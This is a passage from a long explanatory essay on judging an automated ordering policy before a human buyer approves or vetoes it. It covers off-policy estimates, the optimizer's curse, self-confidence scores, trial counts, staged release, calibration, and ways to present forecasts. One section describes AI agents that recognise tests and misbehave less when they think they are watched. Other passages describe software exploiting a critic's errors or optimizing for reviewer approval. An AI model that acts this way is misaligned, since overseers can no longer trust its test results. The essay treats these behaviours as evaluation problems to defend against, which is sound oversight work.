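In the five-week example, one run of high orders that earned 60 would contribute 1,024 × 60/1,000, or about 61, to the estimate, which is more than the new policy's true five-week result of 57. If the buyer finds that a competitor across the street was closed for those five weeks, she should reject the estimate. This would mean that the chain doesn't know how good the new policy is, not that the policy is bad. The chain keeps the old policy while it looks for better evidence.

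Checking a handful of records is much easier than judging a policy with thousands of rules, because the buyer only has to decide whether each record is genuine and typical. She should do this without knowing whether a record helps or hurts the new policy. Otherwise, she could discard the unfavorable ones to get the estimate she wanted.

Inspection works best when a few records dominate the estimate. It would probably miss the festival error, which is spread over half of all high weeks, so no single record stands out. A buyer who noticed festivals in several records might still suspect a pattern, which is a good reason to show her the dates and places as well as the numbers.

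### The best-looking of ten

Even if every single estimate is unbiased, the one the chain selects probably isn't. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this the optimizer's curse. Suppose the software produces ten policies that are all exactly as good as the old one, and the chain estimates the value of each with a standard error of 5. Some estimates come out too high and others too low. On average, the highest of the ten will be 1.54 standard errors above the truth, so the best-looking policy appears to gain about 7.7 when it gains nothing. With 25 policies it would be 9.8, and with 100 it would be 12.5. (These figures assume that the errors are independent and follow a bell curve. If some policies really are much better than the rest, the effect is smaller.)

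Lower bounds have the same problem. If each of ten worthless policies has a 5% chance of passing the test, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. To keep the overall risk near 5%, the chain would have to require 99.5% confidence for each policy.

Learning software is constantly subject to the curse, because in every situation it picks the action with the highest estimated value. This probably partly explains why the learned values in the stroke study were so inflated. It may also explain some of the shortfall at Pinterest, where Zhou and colleagues used the estimates to choose which versions to test, though they don't give a reason for the shortfall themselves.

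One way to avoid the winner's curse is to choose the best-looking policy using one set of records and then estimate its value from another set, which played no part in training or choosing it. The lucky errors that made the policy look best don't carry over to the second estimate. But if the chain has to split its archive in half to do this, the standard error rises from 5 to about 7.1. A trial run would provide new records without the split, though it would require letting the policy act.

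The other remedy, which Smith and Winkler recommended, is to shrink each estimate towards what the chain would have expected beforehand:

$$\hat V_{\text{shrunk}} = m + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}\,(\hat V - m)$$

Here *m* is the average value of such policies, τ is the standard deviation of their true values, and σ is the standard error of the estimate. If *m* is 0 and both τ and σ are 5, an estimate of 10 shrinks to 5. If the policies are all equally good, τ is 0 and every estimate shrinks to *m*. The chain can roughly estimate τ² by taking the variance of many past estimates and subtracting the part due to noise.

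Shrinkage can also change which policy wins. Suppose one policy has an estimate of 8 with a standard error of 2, and another an estimate of 10 with a standard error of 10. With τ still at 5, they shrink to 6.9 and 2, so the chain should prefer the first. Without shrinkage, it would tend to pick the policies it knows least about, since their estimates can be furthest off. Neither remedy helps against confounding, though, because the same unrecorded festivals would affect a fresh set of records from the same shops.

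## Estimating quality from simulations, trial runs and the system's own forecast

The chain needs another way to estimate a new policy's quality if the archive has too few orders like the ones the policy would place, or if the chain opens a kind of shop it has never run. It can simulate the policy, try it on a small scale, or use the software's own forecast of how well the policy will do.

### Scoring a simulated policy

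Factorized Machine Self-Confidence is a method for turning simulated results into a grade that a non-expert can read. The user first sets a standard *z*\*, the lowest result she would accept. The software then simulates its policy many times and measures how far the results land above the standard (*U*, on average) and how far below it (*D*). Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations*, combine the two into a score between −1 and 1, which they call the outcome assessment. In its simplest form it is

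$$I_O = \frac{U - D}{U + D}, \qquad U = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \max(z_i - z^*,\,0), \qquad D = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \max(z^* - z_i,\,0)$$

Suppose ten simulated weeks of a new ordering policy bring 12, 11, 10, 9, 8, 6, 4, −3, −5 and −12 thousand euros more than the old one. With a standard of zero, *U* is 60/10 = 6 and *D* is 20/10 = 2, so the score is 4/8 = 0.5. If the buyer raises the standard to 5 thousand euros, *U* falls to 2.6, *D* rises to 3.6, and the score is −0.16.

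*U* − *D* equals the average result minus the standard, so the score is positive exactly when the average is above the standard. The buyer should therefore set the standard at the fallback's result, which is zero. If she sets it at +5 to be cautious, she gets a negative score for a policy that earns €4,000 a week more than the old one.

The size of the score is less informative than its sign:

| Simulated results | Average | Score |
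|---|---|---|
| Always +0.1 | +0.1 | 1 |
| Half +25, half −5 | +10 | 0.67 |
| 80% +10, 20% −30 | +2 | 0.14 |
| 80% +1, 20% −3 | +0.2 | 0.14 |

A buyer who went by the score would prefer a policy that gains €100 a week to one that gains €10,000. Israelsen and colleagues write that such a score should ideally rise whenever the average result does, but this one doesn't always. They also point out that it can't distinguish small stakes from large ones, as in the last two rows. The buyer should see the average and the range of results next to the score.

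If only success or failure counts, one variant of the score is the chance of success minus the chance of failure. In the shop example, the break-even chance of success is 75%, which gives a score of 0.5. A policy that scores 0.3 would therefore lose money, even though it is more likely to succeed than fail.

In *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022) translated the score into five labels, from "very bad" to "very good", so they could show it to people operating a robot. "Fair" covers scores from −0.25 to 0.25, so it includes policies that beat the standard and policies that fall short of it.

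The formula they print can't be right. At a threshold of zero, which they used, it amounts to

$$OA = \frac{2}{1 + e^{\rho}} - 1, \qquad \rho = \frac{U}{-D}$$

Since ρ is never positive, the score is never negative, and the two "bad" labels can't occur. The ten weeks above give ρ = −3 and a score of 0.91, or "very good". A policy that loses money in every simulation gives ρ = 0 and a score of 0, or "fair", whereas the 2024 formula gives −1. The printed version lacks a logarithm, a minus sign and the distance from the threshold. These omissions are probably mistakes in the write-up, because the paper gives the ratio's range as minus infinity to plus infinity, which is true only of its logarithm. The 2024 formula is the better choice for building such a score.

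Ten simulations are also too few. Dropping the worst of the ten simulated weeks raises the score from 0.5 to 0.76 and changes the label from "good" to "very good". Conlon and colleagues ran 100 simulations for each task, and Israelsen and colleagues ran 10,000 in one of their examples. More runs reduce the noise, but they can't correct flaws in the simulator, such as leaving out local festivals.

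Outcome assessment is one of five factors in the framework, along with the quality of the method that produced the policy, how well the simulator matches the world, how well the task matches what the user wants, and the system's past performance. Israelsen and colleagues work out only outcome assessment and method quality in detail. To rate the method, they compare its simulated results with those of a slower, trusted method.

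This second comparison matters because a low score can mean either a bad policy or a hard task. In the running example, a delivery vehicle has to reach its destination before a pursuer catches it. In one version of the task, even the best possible policy failed slightly more often than it succeeded, so it got a negative score. It would have made sense for a reviewer to ask whether the fallback could do any better.

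### Reassessing when conditions change

A simulated forecast goes out of date when the world changes. The software could rerun its simulations constantly, but that is slow. Event-triggered reassessment reruns them only when something happens that was very unlikely under the forecast.

Before the task, the software simulates it and stores the predicted range of every quantity it will monitor, at every step. During the task, it compares each observation with the stored prediction using the surprise index, the total probability of all outcomes less likely than the one observed. Suppose the prediction for a week was a 60% chance of normal sales, 25% of high sales, 10% of low, 4% of very high and 1% of none. Low sales would have an index of 4% + 1% = 5%, and very high sales 1%. If the index falls below a chosen trigger, the software simulates the rest of the task again from the current situation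 and reports a new score.

Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2023), in *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents*, tried this on a simulated robot that delivered cargo to one of three places while avoiding craters. The robot chose the destination with the highest score and could switch after a reassessment. With the trigger at 5% and 100 deliveries in each condition, reassessment made no difference when the craters stayed where the robot's map showed them. When the researchers moved the craters during the trip, the robot completed significantly more deliveries with reassessment than with a single forecast at the start.

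A sensitive trigger keeps the score accurate but takes more computing time. In *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment*, each check for surprises took 0.003 seconds and each full reassessment took 46 seconds. The robot had 60 seconds to finish its task, but the researchers stopped the clock during assessments. A moving robot often can't wait 46 seconds, though a shop chain easily could. The researchers also tested the surprise check on a real robot, and the index fell as intended when the robot hit sandbags or a cardboard box missing from its model. Only the paper's first author used the reports to decide when to take over, in a demonstration.

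A 5% trigger also produces false alarms. Even if the simulator is exactly right, a monitored quantity will fall below the trigger about one time in 20. If the chain monitors 20 unrelated product groups, at least one will set off a false alarm in 64% of checks, and the buyer will soon learn to ignore the alerts. The software can also miss surprises, because it checks only the quantities its designers chose to monitor.

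I think the best use of the trigger for a veto is to make approvals expire. The buyer approves a policy based on a forecast, and if the first days of sales show that the forecast was badly wrong, the policy goes back to her for another decision.

### Checking the assumptions behind a policy

In assumption-alignment tracking, which doesn't need a simulator, the designers list the software's assumptions and write a small program to check each one. Cao, Gautam and colleagues, in *Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment Using Assumption-Alignment Tracking*, give the example of a robot whose navigation assumes that its sensor readings vary little and that stationary objects stay in the same place on its map. For the shop chain, the list might include suppliers delivering within two days and stock records matching the shelves. Other programs measure how much of the task the software has completed.

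The results of all the checks at time *t* form a list *v*. The forecast of the final cost is then

$$\hat J_{\text{final}} = J_{\text{so far}} + J_{\text{planned}} \times \eta(v)$$

where the planned cost is what the rest of the task should cost if every assumption holds, and η is a correction learned from past runs with similar check results. Suppose the chain has spent 10 on a holiday stocking plan and expects to spend another 40, but deliveries are running late. In the five most similar past cases, the remaining cost came to 1.2, 1.3, 1.5, 1.6 and 1.9 times the plan. The forecasts are therefore 58, 62, 70, 74 and 86. If the budget is 72, three of the five stay within it, and the estimated chance of success is 60%.

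*Improving Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment via Meta-Assessment* (Cao, Crandall and Goodrich, 2023) adds a second model that predicts whether the first model's forecast is correct. The second model bases its prediction on how closely the current situation resembles the past runs, the first forecast's confidence level, and how far along the task is. In tests on a simulated robot and a robot arm that arranged blocks, it was very good at separating correct forecasts from incorrect ones. A chain could use a model like this to choose which forecasts to send to the buyer.

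The method needs past runs in which the assumptions failed. The researchers produced these by running the robots with noisy cameras and other faults, but a shop chain would have to wait for real problems with its suppliers. The checks also can't cover an assumption that nobody thought to list. Cao, Gautam and colleagues concede that designers who write checkers could have spent the same effort on making the robot better at its job.

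### What a clean trial record supports

The chain can try the software on real tasks instead of relying on a simulator, ideally tasks where failure does little harm. If the true failure rate is *r*, the chance that *n* independent trials all succeed is (1 − *r*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With *r* = 2%, this chance drops below 5% at *n* = 149, so after 149 trials without a failure, the chain can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 2%.

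A rough shortcut is to divide 3 by the number of clean trials. Stronger claims quickly become expensive, and so do failures:

| Claim, at 95% confidence | Failures observed | Trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate below 2% | 0 | 149 |
| Failure rate below 2% | 1 | 236 |
| Failure rate below 2% | 2 | 313 |
| Failure rate below 0.1% | 0 | 2,995 |

The chain has to set the number of trials in advance. If it restarts the count after every failure without changing the software, it will eventually get 149 clean trials in a row from software that fails more than 2% of the time.

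The trials also have to be independent. Suppose the 149 trials took place in ten shops, and whether the software works depends entirely on the shop. The chain then has only ten independent trials, and can claim only that the failure rate is below 26%. If the chain changes the software, the count starts again. Collecting 149 weekly trials would take almost three years, so a policy that changes every week can never accumulate them.

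A valid bound on the failure rate doesn't measure how much is lost when the software fails. If a success gains 10 and a failure loses 500, the software breaks even at a failure rate of 1.96%. The exact bound from 149 trials without a failure is 1.99%, which is slightly above the break-even rate, so the trials don't quite show that the software is worth running.

### Shadow running and staged release

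In shadow running, the new policy receives live data and works out its orders, but the old policy still places the real ones. This is a safe way to find crashes, missing data and absurd orders, and to see where the two policies differ. If they agree on 97% of orders, the buyer can concentrate on a sample of the other 3%.

Shadow running can't tell the chain what those different orders would have earned. The new policy also works with shelves that the old one stocked, so any problem that builds up over several weeks of its own orders won't appear. The chain can still check the demand forecasts behind the orders, because customers buy what they want under either policy. (This fails when the shop sells out, since nobody records the sales it missed.)

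A staged release lets the new policy act in a few places first. In the shop example, a harmful proposal loses €30,000 a week, or €600 for each of the 50 shops, and a beneficial one gains €200 per shop. Suppose each shop's weekly result also varies for unrelated reasons, with a standard deviation of €500. The chain runs the policy in five randomly chosen shops for one week, compares them with the other 45, and abandons the policy if the five average more than €200 worse per shop. The comparison has a standard error of about €236, so this rule stops about 95% of harmful policies and 5% of beneficial ones, compared with 70% and 20% for the buyer.

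During the trial week, the chain gives up €1,800, which is 90% of the average gain from running everything. After that, the rule adds about €5,300 for each further week the policy would have run. The trial therefore easily pays for itself if policies last for months. If the chain replaces its policy every week, the trial takes up the whole time the policy would have run.

This result depends on large, immediate effects. If the new policy gained only €40 per shop, the chain would need about 139 such weeks to measure the gain with a standard error of €20. Some harm also takes longer than a week to appear, such as the gradual loss of customers who find the shelves too empty. A buyer who visits the five shops might notice this before it shows up in the sales figures.

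### Qualifying an agent together with its reviewer

When people review some of an agent's work, the chain needs to know how well the agent and its reviewers perform together. An agent that gets 80% of cases right may be fine if somebody catches the 20% it gets wrong. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) propose a way to test this in *READY or Not*. Most of them work at Scale AI, a company that sells data and testing services to AI developers.

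They used 750 medical audits. In each, an agent searches a patient's record to answer a question, such as whether the patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan, and states how confident it is in the answer. A simple rule accepts answers above a confidence cut-off and sends the rest to a person. If the rule accepts a share *c* of answers, of which a share *a* are correct, and the reviewers resolve a share *a<sub>h</sub>* of the rest correctly, the reliability of the arrangement is

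$$R = c\,a + (1-c)\,a_h$$

The researchers chose each agent's cut-off on half the cases, aiming for the least review that would reach the target of 76% plus a safety margin of five points. They then froze the rule and tested it on the other half. An agent qualified only if the lower end of its 95% confidence bound reached 76%. Of the 16 agents, 15 qualified. Five of them show how differently this can go:

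| Agent | Correct without review | Sent to review | Reliability with review | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 75.7% | 21.3% | 84.3% | 81.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% | 85.6% | 82.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% | 82.8% | 79.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 10.9% | 76.2% | 72.5% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 70.9% | 100% | 90.0% | 90.0% |

Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 are about equally accurate, but GPT-5.4 needs a third more review because its stated confidence is worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. GLM-5.2 reached the target on average but not with enough certainty. Gemini-3.1-Pro used only five different confidence values, so no cut-off worked and it qualified only by sending everything to a person. Across a range of targets, 95% of the frozen rules qualified with the safety margin, compared with 46% without it.

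The weak point is *a<sub>h</sub>*, because the researchers assumed that reviewers would be right 90% of the time without having anyone review anything. They also report how accurate reviewers would have to be for each agent to qualify. At 70%, only three of the 16 agents still would. When Anthropic tested people who approved an agent's commands, those people caught far fewer than 70% of the dangerous ones, though judging a command in passing is a different task from auditing a medical record. An owner should measure *a<sub>h</sub>* on the cases the rule sends to reviewers, since these are probably harder than average.

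Meeting a reliability target also doesn't show that the arrangement is worthwhile. Under the 90% assumption, sending every case to a person would give 90% reliability, compared with 85.6% for Sonnet 5 and its reviewers. Using the agent saves about 70 reviews per 100 cases but adds 4.4 errors, so it helps only if avoiding an error is worth fewer than about 16 reviews.

Chatrath and colleagues treat a qualification as valid only for the exact arrangement tested. The owner can recalculate from the existing records if she changes the target or the assumed quality of review, but she has to run the tests again if she changes the agent, its tools or the kind of cases it handles. If an agent fails, she can't adjust the cut-off and retest it on the same held-out cases, because they would no longer be held out.

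### Calibration and the Brier score

Forecasts of success also come from the system itself, or from a critic, a separate model trained to predict how good a proposal is. To judge either, the chain has to compare its forecasts with what happened. Suppose the software gave ten proposals the following chances of success:

| Stated chance | Proposals | Succeeded | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 4 | 80% |
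| 60% | 5 | 2 | 40% |

A reliability diagram plots the observed rate against the stated chance. Perfectly calibrated forecasts lie on the diagonal, and these two points lie below it, which indicates overconfidence. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of forecasts, and here it is 15 percentage points. This is weak evidence because each group has only five forecasts. Even if the 90% forecasts were perfectly calibrated, there would be a 41% chance of at least one failure among the five.

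The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where success counts as 1 and failure as 0:

$$B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (q_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower scores are better. Giving every proposal a 60% chance, the overall success rate, would score 0.24. The software's ten forecasts are barely better, at 0.225. If the chain corrected them to 80% and 40%, the score would fall to 0.20.

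The person who always answers 60% is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts can't help anyone choose between proposals. That requires discrimination, which means giving successes higher forecasts than failures. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The ten forecasts have an AUROC of 0.71. Poor calibration is easy to correct if the chain has enough past results, but correcting it can't add discrimination.

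### How well agents predict their own success

In the medical audits, the stated confidence of the 16 agents had an AUROC between 0.56 and 0.71, so the best of them did about as well as the ten forecasts above. The more accurate agents were no better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. Selecting by confidence helped somewhat. Sonnet 5 was right in 72.5% of all cases and in 83.7% of the half it was most confident about, though that still left about one answer in six wrong. Google's Gemini models stated 100% confidence in up to 73% of cases, and a confidence cut-off can't separate those cases from one another.

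These agents gave their confidence after finishing the audit and seeing all the evidence. People deciding whether to veto a plan need the forecast before the agent has met any obstacles, when forecasting is presumably harder. Other tests in 2025 and 2026 generally found that language models were overconfident about tasks they hadn't started, but better than chance at predicting which ones they would complete. The chain can therefore use their forecasts to sort proposals, but it shouldn't take a stated 90% at face value until it has checked such forecasts against results on its own tasks.

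### When the critic becomes the target

A critic can be accurate when the chain first tests it and then become less accurate because the software trains against it. Training rewards whatever the critic scores highly, including proposals it scores highly by mistake.

Suppose the critic learned from an archive in which every long weekend was sunny, so it overrates policies that stock up heavily before long weekends. Among policies it gives a 90% chance of success, ordinary ones succeed 90% of the time, but heavy stockers succeed only 30% of the time. At first, just 2% of the policies rated this highly are heavy stockers, and the forecast comes true 89% of the time. The software then trains to get high scores from the critic, and soon half of the highly rated policies are heavy stockers. Although the critic hasn't changed, its forecast now comes true only 60% of the time, well below the 75%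 that the chain needs to break even.

Training a system against a critic does more damage than the optimizer's curse, because it steers the system toward the critic's errors and can take it far from the critic's own training data. In experiments with language models, the critic's score typically keeps rising while the quality it was supposed to measure levels off and then falls.

The chain can use one critic for training and another for the veto, and never use the second to train or select policies. The two should learn from different data, or they may make the same mistakes about long weekends. If the software learns from which proposals the buyer lets through, it can also start optimizing for her approval. The chain should then expect her hit rate to fall over time and keep measuring it on new proposals.

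### When a model recognises the test

All of these tests assume that the system will behave the same way in use as it did in testing. The chain's ordering software has no obvious way to distinguish a trial from ordinary business, but an AI agent can often recognize a trial from the wording of a task, invented names or a suspiciously empty file system.

Suppose an agent misbehaves in 5% of real tasks but never in a task it recognises as a test. If it recognised none of 149 trials, it would have about a 0.05% chance of completing them all without misbehaving. If it recognises 80% of them, it misbehaves in only 1% of trials, and that chance rises to 22%. More trials of the same kind wouldn't solve the problem, because they would still measure a mixture of test behaviour and real behaviour.

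Since 2025, developers and outside testers have reported that advanced models sometimes write in their reasoning that they are probably in a test. In some experiments, researchers weakened the internal signals linked to this recognition, and the models then misbehaved more often. This suggests that recognising a test can change how a model behaves. How much this distorts a typical test is unclear. A model can recognise a test without writing that it has, and it can also mistake real work for a test.

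Realistic tests reduce the problem, and the most realistic ones use real work. In shadow running, the agent receives the same requests that it would in use, so there may be nothing to show that it is being tested, as long as its tools respond normally. A staged release is more realistic still, because the agent's actions take effect. If the failure rate is clearly higher in the first weeks of use than it was in the tests, the owner should discount the next version's test results too.

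## Showing the estimate to the person who decides

An accurate quality estimate does no good if the buyer ignores it, misreads it or follows it when she knows better. The chain can show her a number, a label, the records behind the estimate or examples of what the policy would do, and can ask for her opinion beforehand or afterwards. Researchers have tested most of these choices one at a time, usually on people recruited online to do a short, unfamiliar task.

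### A robot that forecasts its own success

Conlon and colleagues used the five labels, from "very bad" to "very good", in an experiment where 155 online participants guided a simulated robot across a grid of about 30 by 7 squares. Participants could let the robot drive itself or drive it square by square, and they could switch between the two or abort the task at any time. Debris knocked the robot off course when it was driving itself, and the task failed if the robot drove into a crater. The map was dark except for places the robot had visited or could currently sense.

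Everyone did some tasks with no forecast. Before the other tasks, they read a sentence such as "The green robot has good confidence in navigating to the goal". One group got informed confidence labels, which came from simulations of that task, while the other got labels the software picked at random. The researchers also gave some participants a robot that drove well and others one that made half its moves at random. They didn't tell anyone which robot or which kind of forecast they had.

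Participants started each task with 5 points, which counted towards a cash bonus. They lost all 5 for a failure, 3 for aborting and 0.1 for each move they made by hand. Letting the robot drive was therefore worth 5 points times its chance of success, and aborting was worth 2, so aborting was better only if the robot's chance was below 40%.

Tasks failed significantly less often when participants saw informed forecasts than when they saw none, but participants also aborted more tasks. Aborting a task that would have failed saves 2 points, and aborting one that would have succeeded loses 3. The extra aborts therefore raised scores only if more than 60% of those tasks would have failed. Conlon and colleagues compared outcomes rather than points, so it's unclear how much participants gained overall.

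They report an effect size (Cramér's V) of 0.22, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Recalculating it from their test statistic and 904 tasks gives only about 0.15. Both figures cover successes, failures and aborts together, so they partly reflect the rise in aborts. The test also treats the tasks as independent, although each participant did several, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

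Participants' stated trust in the robot's capability (p = 0.06) and reliability (p = 0.25) rose slightly, but neither rise was significant. By contrast, a robot that drove well raised trust by about one standard deviation. The small change after forecasts doesn't count against them, because an accurate forecast should lower trust before a hard task. Israelsen and colleagues interpret a similarly small rise in another robot experiment as a sign that people's expectations matched what the robot could do.

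People drove by hand more when the label was "bad" or "very bad", but they tended to follow the label whether or not it was accurate. The researchers left the random forecasts out of their test of failures, so the test can't separate the benefit of an accurate forecast from the effect of reading any warning.

A grid world also differs from the buyer's job in ways that matter for a veto:

- Participants could approve the robot, watch it and take over halfway. The buyer has to decide before anything happens.
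- The simulations used the same grid as the task, so the forecasts had none of the errors that come from an unrealistic simulator. (They apparently assumed good driving in every case, though, so they would have been too optimistic for the robots that drove badly.)
- The robot had planned its route using the whole map, while participants saw only part of it. The buyer may know things the software doesn't.
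- Aborting had a fixed, known price, and a failure cost only a small bonus.

### A confidence level for each case

Some of the best evidence for showing a forecast comes from professionals. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, had 30 instructor pilots each fly 28 approaches in a moving flight simulator. A neural network helped them detect ice on the aircraft and respond to it. Half the pilots learned only the aid's overall reliability. The other half saw its confidence in the current case and the recent trend, according to slides published by NDIA, an American defence industry association.

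The pilots who saw the aid's current confidence had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice. They also estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely and were more likely to reverse their first response if it wasn't working. A buyer who decides beforehand mostly can't reverse her response in this way. But she can also choose between an average for the software as a whole and a forecast for this week's proposal, and the study supports using the forecast.

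Following the forecast more sensibly doesn't always lead to better decisions. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, asked 72 people to predict from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Each participant made a prediction, received help from a program, and then chose between their own prediction and the program's. When participants could see the program's confidence, they switched to its answer more often if that confidence was above 80%. Even those who had to choose without seeing the program's answer did this, and their task is close to approving a policy based on its forecast.

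The participants' final accuracy didn't improve. The program was right 75% of the time and the participants 65%, and they were less accurate than the program at every level of confidence. The cases that were hard for the program were hard for them too. They could correctly tell from a low confidence score that the program might be wrong, but they had no better answer to replace its answer with, so they would have done at least as well by accepting every answer.

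Zhang and colleagues also gave half the participants a fact that the program lacked, the person's marital status, and told them that the program lacked it. This didn't help either, but the advantage was small because the program was nearly as accurate without that fact as with it. In a second experiment, nine people saw a chart of how much each fact had contributed to the program's answer. The chart had no visible effect on when they trusted the program, but nine people are too few to rule one out.

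A newer experiment compares several kinds of evidence. Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates*, studied robot foundation models, which are general-purpose programs that turn an instruction in words and camera images into a robot's movements. The 101 online participants whose answers they analysed saw 16 household tasks. Before each one, they got some combination of four facts:

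- the robot's estimated chance of success
- the most likely way it would fail
- its success rate on a similar task
- a way it had failed on a similar task

They then watched a video of the robot succeeding or failing, chosen to match its real success rate.

Only the robot's estimate of its own success made people's predictions significantly better. With it, they were right 61.9% of the time. But the robots succeeded at about 66% of the tasks on average, so someone who always predicted success would have done slightly better. Part of this shortfall may come from the scoring. Sheidlower and colleagues never asked for a yes-or-no prediction, and they counted neutral answers as predictions of failure.

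When participants were most confident that the robot would succeed, the average estimate they had seen was only about 76%. In the shop example, where a failure loses three times what a success gains, a policy with a 76% chance of success is worth just €400 a week. A buyer who feels sure at 76% would treat a borderline policy as safe. The chain can help by printing the break-even chance of 75% next to the forecast.

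The chain's description of its software can also sway the buyer. In *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors*, Spain and Bliss had 41 students look for a target in a radar image with help from a detection program. Some students read that the program was highly advanced and others read that it was obsolete, but its advice was equally accurate for both groups. When the images were poor and the program was 75% confident, students who had read that it was advanced reported a target in 20.3 of 24 trials on average, compared with 17.8 for the others.

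Students also reported more targets that weren't there as the program's confidence rose. When a poor image had no target, they reported one 41% of the time at 25% confidence and 81% of the time at 75% confidence. Spain and Bliss compare this to automation bias, but it may be partly sensible, because the program's confidence matched how often a target was present. Someone who can barely see the image should say "target" more readily when one is likely.

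### Examples of what the policy would do

A buyer who has only a number can't recognise a foolish order. Showing her every order would take too long, so the software has to choose examples. One approach is to show critical states, the situations in which the choice of action matters most. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, call a situation *s* critical if

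$$\max_a Q(s,a) - \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_a Q(s,a) > t$$

Here *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the software's estimate of the return from action *a* in situation *s*, |*A*| is the number of possible actions, and *t* is a threshold. The left side is the gap between the highest estimate and the average estimate. Suppose a shop can place a small, medium or large order. On an ordinary Tuesday, these would earn 9, 10 and 9.5, so the gap is 0.5. Before a long weekend, they would earn 2, 8 and 20, so the gap is 10. With a threshold of 5, the software would show the buyer only the long-weekend decision.

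In the first study, 72 people judged a policy for the video game Pong. Some saw a few critical states with the action the policy would take in each. Others read only that it "wins in 95% of cases". People who saw the policy do something wrong in a critical state trusted it much less than those who saw only correct actions. But people didn't rate the policy significantly lower when the states they saw left out a dangerous situation, even though the omission meant the policy hadn't recognised that situation as critical.

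The software picks the critical states using its own estimates, so if it has never learned that a heatwave empties the drinks shelves, it won't list heatwaves. This is a serious weakness for a veto, because the buyer has to notice that heatwaves are missing. Before showing her the list, the chain could ask her to name the five situations that worry her most, though Huang and colleagues didn't test this.

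Their second study compared two driving policies, one trained for 10,000 rounds and the other for 3,000. Sixty people saw either ten critical states from each policy, ten random states, or a minute of driving. They then rated how likely they would be to take control in new traffic situations. Only the people who had seen critical states were significantly more inclined to take over from the less-trained policy. Their stated trust showed the same pattern, but the difference was not significant.

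The two policies performed similarly overall, with the better one crashing once every 700 steps and the other once every 640. Seeing critical states therefore helped people notice a difference that crash rates would barely show. However, the researchers measured people's intentions rather than their actual driving. People who saw critical states were also less inclined to take control from either policy, so showing these states could lower a reviewer's hit rate if she mostly sees convincing examples.

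Policy summaries show short clips instead of single states. HIGHLIGHTS (Amir and Amir, 2018) selects moments when the policy's choice of action greatly affects the outcome. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) describes such a summary as *k* clips of *l* consecutive steps each. With *k* = 5 and *l* = 7, the buyer might see five week-long clips of one shop's daily orders.

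If each policy gets its own summary, the clips may show different situations, and then the buyer can't compare the policies. Amitai and Amir (2021), in *I Don't Think So*, showed people situations in which two agents would act differently. This helped them identify the better agent more than separate HIGHLIGHTS summaries did. The result applies quite directly to the buyer, who always has to compare the new policy with the current rule. Shadow running gives the chain a list of such differences, and the chain can show her the ones with the most money at stake.

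A language model could also describe the policy in words. *From Actions to Words* (2025) presents a way to test such descriptions against HIGHLIGHTS clips. Participants read or watch a summary, then see three 20-second videos of different agents and pick the agent that the summary describes. The test used a goal-directed agent, a short-sighted one and one that acted at random. These are much easier to tell apart than two sensible ordering rules, so a chain that wants written summaries should check whether its buyer can match them to real orders from similar policies. Asking her which format she prefers wouldn't show this, because people can like a fluent description that leaves out the policy's worst behavior.

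### Asking the buyer to judge first

If the buyer sees a forecast of 80% before she has thought about the proposal, she may look only for reasons to agree with it. Cognitive forcing features in an interface make people think before they accept a recommendation, for example by asking for their own answer first. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) found that such features significantly reduced overreliance on AI compared with showing explanations of its recommendations.

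The features helped most among people who enjoy demanding thinking, so a chain might get little from them if its buyer wants to finish quickly. People also tended to perform better with the designs they liked and trusted less, which makes satisfaction surveys a poor way to choose a screen. Similarly, between 63% and 84% of participants in Sheidlower and colleagues' study rated each of the four kinds of information useful, although only one kind had improved their predictions.

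Less overreliance should raise the hit rate *h*. It could also raise the false-veto rate *f*, if a buyer who has written down "I don't like this" defends her first opinion against a good forecast. Thinking harder also can't give her knowledge she lacks. Zhang and colleagues made all participants predict first, and the person-program pairs still did no better than the program alone.

Judging first also helps the chain. If the buyer records how confident she is before she sees the estimate, the chain can later check whether her opinion predicted anything that the estimate missed. Once she has seen the estimate, her own opinion is mixed with it.

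### When a calibrated forecast still misleads

A well-calibrated forecast can still be hard to use. It is sensible for the buyer to trust a policy more when the forecast is higher, and more when she feels better about it herself. But Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, proved that in some situations nobody who does this can make the best decisions, even if the forecast is perfectly calibrated.

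Take 200 proposals that each gain 10 if they succeed and lose 30 if they fail. The software gives half of them a 90% chance and half an 80% chance, and the buyer records her own view before she sees the forecast:

| Forecast | Buyer's view | Proposals | Succeeded | Total from running them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Confident | 80 | 78 (97.5%) | +720 |
| 90% | Doubtful | 20 | 12 (60%) | −120 |
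| 80% | Confident | 50 | 41 (82%) | +140 |
| 80% | Doubtful | 50 | 39 (78%) | +60 |

The forecasts are perfectly calibrated, since 90 of the first 100 proposals succeed and 80 of the second 100 do. The buyer's opinion is also informative, because the proposals she likes succeed more often. Running every proposal brings 800, and vetoing every one she doubts brings 860. The best choice is to veto only the 20 proposals that she doubts and the software rates at 90%, which brings 920. She would therefore have to overrule the software only when it is most confident.

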